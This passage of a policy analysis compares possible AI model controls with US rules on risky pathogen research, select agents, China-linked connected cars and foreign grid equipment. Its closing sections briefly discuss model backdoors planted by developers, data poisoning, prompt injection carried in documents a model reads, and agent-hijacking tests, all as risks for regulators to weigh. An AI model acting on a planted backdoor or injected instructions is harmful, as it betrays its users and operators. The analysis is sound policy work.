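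A scientist whose work might produce one of these outcomes must submit it to a new independent review body, which should normally respond within 90 days. Scientists must certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

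Earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens. The new one can apply to any biological agent, depending on what the experiment might do to it. A list is predictable but misses unlisted agents, much as a compute threshold misses small, dangerous models. A test based on outcomes can catch an unlisted danger, but it requires scientists to predict the results of their experiments. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that critics who find the wording too vague include some supporters of tighter regulation. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, thought that agencies could apply this one either too loosely or too strictly. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall considered it an attempt to discourage infectious disease research in general.

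The American Society for Microbiology made a similar complaint. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that detects and treats disease. The policy does allow for the development of essential medical products and directs reviewers to weigh that benefit. Its effect will depend largely on how agencies apply it, and some of its deadlines run until January 2027.

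The policy works almost entirely through conditions on federal money. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must also report relevant experiments paid for by others, but institutions without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new statute. The gap in coverage is large. A 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service put about a quarter of American research on human pathogens in the private sector.

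### The laws passed after the anthrax attacks

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. Congress responded in 2002 with a law regulating the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as "select agents". Earlier rules had mainly covered shipments between laboratories. The new law required everyone who possessed, used or transferred a select agent to register with the government, regardless of who funded the work. Laboratories must have security, safety and emergency plans, and violations can bring fines. In 2023, 226 organisations and 8,599 people were registered.

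The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Rules on who may handle a biological agent suit that kind of threat well, since an insider already has the knowledge and mainly needs access to the material. They would do less against someone who made a virus from its published genetic sequence.

Deaths helped to produce a statute that binds private companies, whereas fears about gain-of-function research have so far produced only funding rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that there is no overarching federal laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, and calls the select agent programme a partial exception. Presidents have paused, replaced and cancelled the research policies, but Congress's 2002 select agent scheme remains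 in force, and the 2026 policy does not change it.

### Are AI models like encryption or like pathogens?

Model weights are easy to copy, like encryption software. A pathogen is much harder to obtain and handle. The table compares the three.

| | Strong encryption software | Model weights | Enhanced virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the first one | A skilled programmer | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | A skilled team and a specialised laboratory |
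| Making another copy | Almost free | Almost free, but running a large model takes expensive hardware | Requires a laboratory, living cells and skill |
| Main US control | Export licences | No settled system | Funding conditions, and registration for listed agents |
| Recall after release | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible if it spreads |

Critics of the June 2026 order have defended the comparison with software. The *Harvard Law Review* essay relied on it, and Legion LegalTech's claim about informational materials resembles Bernstein's argument. Anthropic's point that weaker models offered the same help is similar to the old dispute over foreign encryption products.

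But encryption differs greatly from a model that finds and exploits software flaws, which weakens this comparison. A thief who has strong encryption still can't read a bank's encrypted messages, but a thief who has such a model may break into the bank before it has made its repairs, even if the bank has the model too. The case for giving everyone strong encryption rested on its being mainly a protective tool. A hacking model may protect more than it harms in the long run, but that depends on how fast defenders work.

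Bernstein's free speech argument may not apply to model weights either. The Ninth Circuit protected source code because scientists use it to explain their ideas, and stressed that it was not protecting all software. People cannot read a billion weights as an explanation. A licence requirement for publishing AI papers or readable training code would be much more like the rules Bernstein challenged.

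The comparison with pathogens fits best when the feared misuse is a biological weapon. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological security (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats AI models and pathogens as parts of one problem, and its chapter on prevention covers general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialised AI tools, screening of DNA orders and laboratory regulation. This makes sense because someone with a model still needs materials and practical skill, and models did not clearly supply that skill in the biology trial described earlier. Controls on listed agents and DNA orders can therefore stop some people whom a model has helped, including those using a downloaded model that no vendor monitors.

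Under the administration's policy, a scientist may use AI to design a new biological agent without falling under the 2026 prohibition, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government will monitor this AI design work instead of refusing to fund it, even though its 2025 AI plan warned that AI could help malicious people make pathogens.

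The policy treats a design on a computer more leniently, with good reason, because the design cannot infect anyone. Some scientists suggest AI and computer modelling as safer substitutes for dangerous experiments. But the policy is not entirely consistent, because it also counts dangerous information among the harms of research, and a digital design can spread as easily as a program.

The comparison with pathogens mostly does not hold for hacking. Someone who wants to attack a fuel depot's computers needs no regulated material, and an ordinary computer with internet access may be enough. No supplier or laboratory inspector could intervene at a later stage, so limits on access to the model matter more.

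Funding conditions would also be much weaker in AI. The government pays for a lot of biological research, so losing grants for five years is a serious threat to a university, but private investors pay for most of the training of leading models. The government's closest equivalent to withholding grants is its power as a customer. As the next section shows, rules on what the government buys or lets into the country also raise problems.

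## Connected cars and power equipment: controls on products that could be sabotaged

Many new cars and much of the equipment that feeds solar power into the grid stay connected to their manufacturers over the internet. Manufacturers use these connections to fix faults and install updates, but anyone who controls one might also be able to disable the product. US officials have used emergency powers to keep out suppliers that a hostile government could order to do this. Their fear is very similar to the one in the 2024 AI proposal, that hostile actors could disable or manipulate something people rely on.

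### The 2019 emergency over foreign technology

On 15 May 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign technology in Executive Order 13873, which appeared in the Federal Register (2019). The president found that foreign adversaries were "increasingly creating and exploiting vulnerabilities" in information and communications technology. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It let the Commerce Secretary block purchases, imports and uses of such technology on two conditions:

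- A foreign adversary has a hold over the supplier. It owns or controls the company, or has the legal power to direct it.
- The transaction is dangerous. It creates an undue risk of sabotage or subversion, an undue risk of catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

The last kind of risk is broad enough to cover almost any security concern, so the condition about the supplier is the main limit on the power. The order did not name a country or describe an incident. In January 2021 the Commerce Department listed the foreign adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

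The order did not ban any particular product. The secretary had to make a finding before blocking a deal, and could agree on safeguards instead. The secretary also had to report every year on whether the measures were still necessary, a check that the 2024 AI proposal lacked. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency for seven years, apparently most recently in May 2026, so the word "emergency" now refers more to its legal status than to a sudden danger.

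### The 2025 rule on connected cars

BIS proposed a rule on cars under this power in September 2024, the same month as its AI reporting proposal. The final version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), appeared on 16 January 2025 and took effect on 17 March. It covers two systems:

- The connectivity system is the hardware and software that let a car exchange data with the outside world by radio, for example over mobile networks, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.
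- The automated driving system is the software that takes over the driving itself. The rule covers only systems that go beyond assisting a human driver.

The bans start at different times, according to BIS.

| What the rule prohibits | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with connectivity or automated driving software from suppliers linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of new connected cars by manufacturers with sufficient ties to China or Russia, even if they build the cars in the United States | Model year 2027 |
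| Importing connectivity hardware from suppliers linked to China or Russia | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

Certain importers and manufacturers must certify each year that they comply. A company can apply for permission to make an otherwise prohibited sale, and it can appeal if BIS refuses.

BIS based its reasoning on Chinese and Russian laws that let officials demand a company's data and cooperation, often in secret. Companies in China must also report software flaws to the authorities before repairing them, which gives the state a stock of flaws to exploit. BIS added that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had already positioned themselves inside the networks of US critical infrastructure. It concluded that either government could use a supplier to collect data on drivers and sensitive sites, or to interfere with the cars. For example, a software update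 could open a door while the car was moving, or many cars could stop at once and block important roads.

### How good was the evidence about cars?

In the best-known demonstration, in July 2015, two American security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from several miles away through its internet-connected entertainment system. A journalist from *Wired*, who had agreed to the test, was driving on a motorway when they cut the transmission. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to repair the software.

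The Jeep case shows that an outsider can sabotage an ordinary car remotely. It is weaker support for banning Chinese and Russian suppliers, because the flaw was accidental and in an American brand's car, and the rule would not have prevented it. BIS can reply that sabotage would be easier for a hostile supplier, which could build in a flaw instead of finding one.

The rule cites a later experiment in which researchers installed malicious software on a car's connectivity system and gained control over features including acceleration and the heated seats. But they did this by interfering with the voltage of a processor, which normally requires physical access to the car.

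BIS's best evidence that a state would abuse software updates is an attack on office computers. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a SolarWinds update that affected more than 18,000 users, including nine US government agencies. SolarWinds is an American company that the Russians hacked, so a ban on Russian suppliers would not have stopped this attack either.

One member of the public told BIS that the threats were hypothetical and that Chinese and Russian companies had good reason to avoid an act that might start a conflict. BIS acknowledged that many of the risks were "forward-looking", but answered that a government might still decide the strategic benefit was worth the risk. There appears to be no publicly known case of a hostile state remotely sabotaging a car. The evidence for the rule was therefore a demonstration by friendly researchers and an inference from how the Chinese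 and Russian governments had behaved elsewhere.

*China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that new cars in China with smart driver assistance will have to support safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. This is a safety standard for the Chinese market, not evidence of a plan to sabotage anyone. But if manufacturers left these functions in exported cars, officials in Beijing would have a ready-made way to interfere with those cars.

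### The rule in practice

The rule has affected companies that few Americans would think of as Chinese. In June 2026, Ford asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department denied Polestar permission. Polestar is a Swedish electric car brand with close ties to the Chinese carmaker Geely. *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company must stop US sales from model year 2027.

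The department refused even though Polestar builds one of its models in South Carolina (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). The decision fits the rule's reasoning, because where a car is built has little bearing on who can send it software. But a ban based on a company's ties can also exclude a car whose software is safe.

Congress may soon write a stricter ban into law. On 3 December 2026, four members from both parties announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. The bans would phase in from January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). Neither chamber has passed the bill (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*).

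A statute would give the policy a firmer legal basis than an emergency declaration that presidents renew every May. However, the sponsors' statements in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) are at least as much about jobs and Chinese subsidies as about security. Protecting American carmakers is a legitimate aim for Congress, but it gives officials and companies a reason to overstate the danger of sabotage. Something similar could happen with AI, since American developers would also benefit from a ban on Chinese competitors.

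### The 2020 order on grid equipment

A year after the technology order, President Trump (2020) declared a separate emergency over the electricity grid in *Executive Order 13920*, which repeated much of the earlier order's wording. He alleged that foreign adversaries were creating and exploiting vulnerabilities in the bulk-power system, the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks. He found that buying their equipment without restriction would help them do so, "with potentially catastrophic effects". He again did not name a country or describe an incident.

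The order covered 18 kinds of equipment, from transformers and backup generators to industrial control systems. It immediately prohibited new purchases from suppliers under an adversary's control if the Energy Secretary found them too risky, and it overrode existing contracts. But the secretary had 150 days to write the detailed rules, so utilities at first had no list of banned suppliers to consult.

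The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that federal officials had taken a Chinese-made transformer to Sandia National Laboratories in 2019. This may have prompted the order, but the government does not appear to have published any findings about the transformer.

The administration issued only one measure under the order, the Department of Energy's *Prohibition Order Securing Critical Defense Facilities* (2021), according to Mayer Brown's *Another One Bites the Dust* (2021). It stopped certain utilities from buying or installing specified Chinese equipment that directly served important defence sites. The department had determined that China was "equipped and actively planning to undermine" the bulk-power system, as quoted in Reed Smith's *US Department of Energy issues prohibition order* (2021). This claim is more specific than the president's, but it concerns a plan rather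 than an attack through Chinese equipment.

The prohibition took effect on 16 January 2021. Four days later President Biden suspended the underlying order for 90 days. After the suspension ended, the Department of Energy revoked the prohibition, and it expected the emergency to expire on 1 May. Its *Revocation of Prohibition Order Securing Critical Defense Facilities* (2021) accepted that hostile states were targeting the energy sector, but the department wanted a "stable policy environment" while it developed a strategy it could administer.

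The Department of Energy immediately replaced the ban with a request for information from the public. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Energy Revokes December 2020 Prohibition Order* (2021) welcomed this, because some utilities had struggled to work out how to comply with vague terms. An emergency over a potentially catastrophic danger had produced one narrow ban, which was in force for four days. A change of president explains much of this, but the order was also easy to abandon because it had given the public so little evidence.

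### Evidence about remotely controlled equipment

More recent concern is mostly about inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries into the form the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer can monitor and update them. A single home inverter is unimportant to the grid, but a manufacturer may be able to reach a very large number at once. If each supplies 8 kilowatts, switching off 125,000 would remove 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large power station.

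In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. Such a radio could let someone bypass the firewall a utility uses to block outside commands. But Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The radios may also have an innocent purpose, such as maintenance. The report is a good reason to inspect equipment, but it does not prove that anyone planned sabotage.

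Reuters also described a November 2024 incident in which someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and other countries. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. It is better evidence than the radios in one respect, because working equipment stopped on a command from abroad, but the apparent motive was commercial. The maintenance contractor faces the same kind of danger if its AI vendor closes its account.

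Hostile states can attack a power grid without supplying its equipment. In December 2015, hackers whom the US government has linked to Russia cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by breaking into the utilities' computers. A utility that buys only from friendly countries is therefore still open to attack if its passwords and networks are weak.

US restrictions have grown much faster than the public evidence. In July 2026, the Trump administration banned new foreign-made inverters and advanced robots, with officials warning of blackouts and espionage (Hendel, 2026, *Trump admin bans foreign-made robots, power gear amid fears of Chinese influence*). Within a month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that use radio, narrowed its inverter restrictions (Casper, 2026, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*). The Chinese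 embassy in Washington had already objected to the "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to the state-run *Global Times* (Ma, 2026, *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*).

At the end of August, the president went further and banned imports of inverters, transformers and large batteries. *Trump cites 'unusual and extraordinary threat' in executive order* (Colthorpe, 2026) quotes the phrase that the emergency powers act requires. In November, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reported that the industry supported the aim but thought restrictions should depend on a component's function and capability rather than its origin.

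The industry's argument is sound, even though it has an interest in cheap imports. An inverter with its own modem can receive remote commands, but a basic transformer, which is mostly steel, copper and oil, cannot unless it has electronic controls. A rule based on function could require utilities to control the remote connection themselves, whoever made the device. This would also protect them if a friendly manufacturer had been careless or been hacked.

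### Naming the adversary

Because the car rule names China and Russia, a carmaker can check who owns its suppliers and work out which suppliers to replace. The 2024 AI proposal referred only to "hostile actors", which gave developers no such starting point. The vagueness is partly unavoidable, since anyone who can edit a web page might be able to poison a model or plant a prompt injection. Banning Chinese developers would not stop a Chinese intelligence officer from attacking an American model in either way.

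A ban based on origin would make more sense if the contractor wanted to build its maintenance assistant on a Chinese model. The developer would be subject to the same Chinese laws that make BIS worry about car suppliers, and could plant a backdoor before release. The 2019 order covers software for processing information, so the Commerce Department could probably use it to restrict Chinese models without a new emergency declaration. The department could not use the order against an American vendor such as Anthropic unless it showed that a foreign adversary controlled the company or could direct it. The Pentagon relied instead on procurement statutes, one of which covers harm by "any person".

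### Demonstrated and inferred attacks

The Jeep demonstration is roughly comparable to the government's tests of AI agent hijacking, published in January 2025, because in both, friendly testers made a working product do something dangerous. But officials writing the car rule could draw on a test that was nine years old, while the agent tests appeared four months after the AI proposal.

For the grid, officials could cite a real attack by hackers linked to a hostile state, though not one carried out through equipment from such a state. Nobody has publicly shown that a hostile state has tampered with a leading AI model after its release. The car and grid rules therefore had better evidence behind them than the AI proposal did, but they also did much more than ask companies questions. Polestar lost its American market over a kind of attack that no state is known to have carried out. Before banning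 an AI model on similar grounds, officials should at least be able to show that a hostile government controls its developer and that the feared tampering works in tests.

### Public comment and immediate orders

The car rule rests on a declared emergency, but BIS still consulted the public twice. It began in March 2024 with 35 questions and a list of six vehicle systems it might regulate. After 57 responses, it cut the list to two. It received 101 comments on the detailed proposal and then reduced the paperwork. It also left buses and other commercial vehicles for a separate rule.

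Without enough of this work, utilities had to guess what the 2020 grid order meant, and the FCC had to narrow its inverter ban after announcing it. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of the June 2026 export order, which officials withdrew 18 days later.

Consultation on the car rule took less than 11 months, and the first bans applied only from model year 2027. BIS called the danger "urgent", but it could wait because few Chinese cars were on American roads and most of the danger was still in the future. Officials who believe that criminals are about to use a model for hacking cannot wait 11 months. The car rule is a better guide for slower dangers, such as growing dependence on a supplier that a foreign government controls.

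### Replacing and inspecting AI models

AI models are usually much easier to replace than cars or power transformers. Drivers keep their cars for years, and a utility may wait years for a large transformer. The contractor might switch its assistant to another vendor's model in a few days, although it would then have to test the new model's answers. When Fable 5 disappeared, customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Replacement takes longer when a model is part of many systems, which is presumably why the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude. A government can reduce its exposure cheaply by requiring important users to keep a tested substitute ready, which would be very expensive for transformers.

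Models are much harder to inspect than hardware, because an engineer cannot find a backdoor in the weights the way one might find a hidden radio in an inverter. The car rule already deals partly with AI tampering, because many of the automated driving systems it covers contain neural networks and share this problem. BIS wrote that even a carmaker that buys such a system probably does not know all the data behind it, and that this opacity leaves the system vulnerable to "poisoned data injection".

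Disconnection also protects a model less than it protects a car or an inverter. A utility can block remote access to an inverter by removing its modem, and a car without a connection cannot receive a malicious update. A contractor who runs a downloaded model offline likewise prevents its vendor from interfering remotely, but the manuals and repair records that the model reads could still trigger a backdoor or carry a prompt injection.
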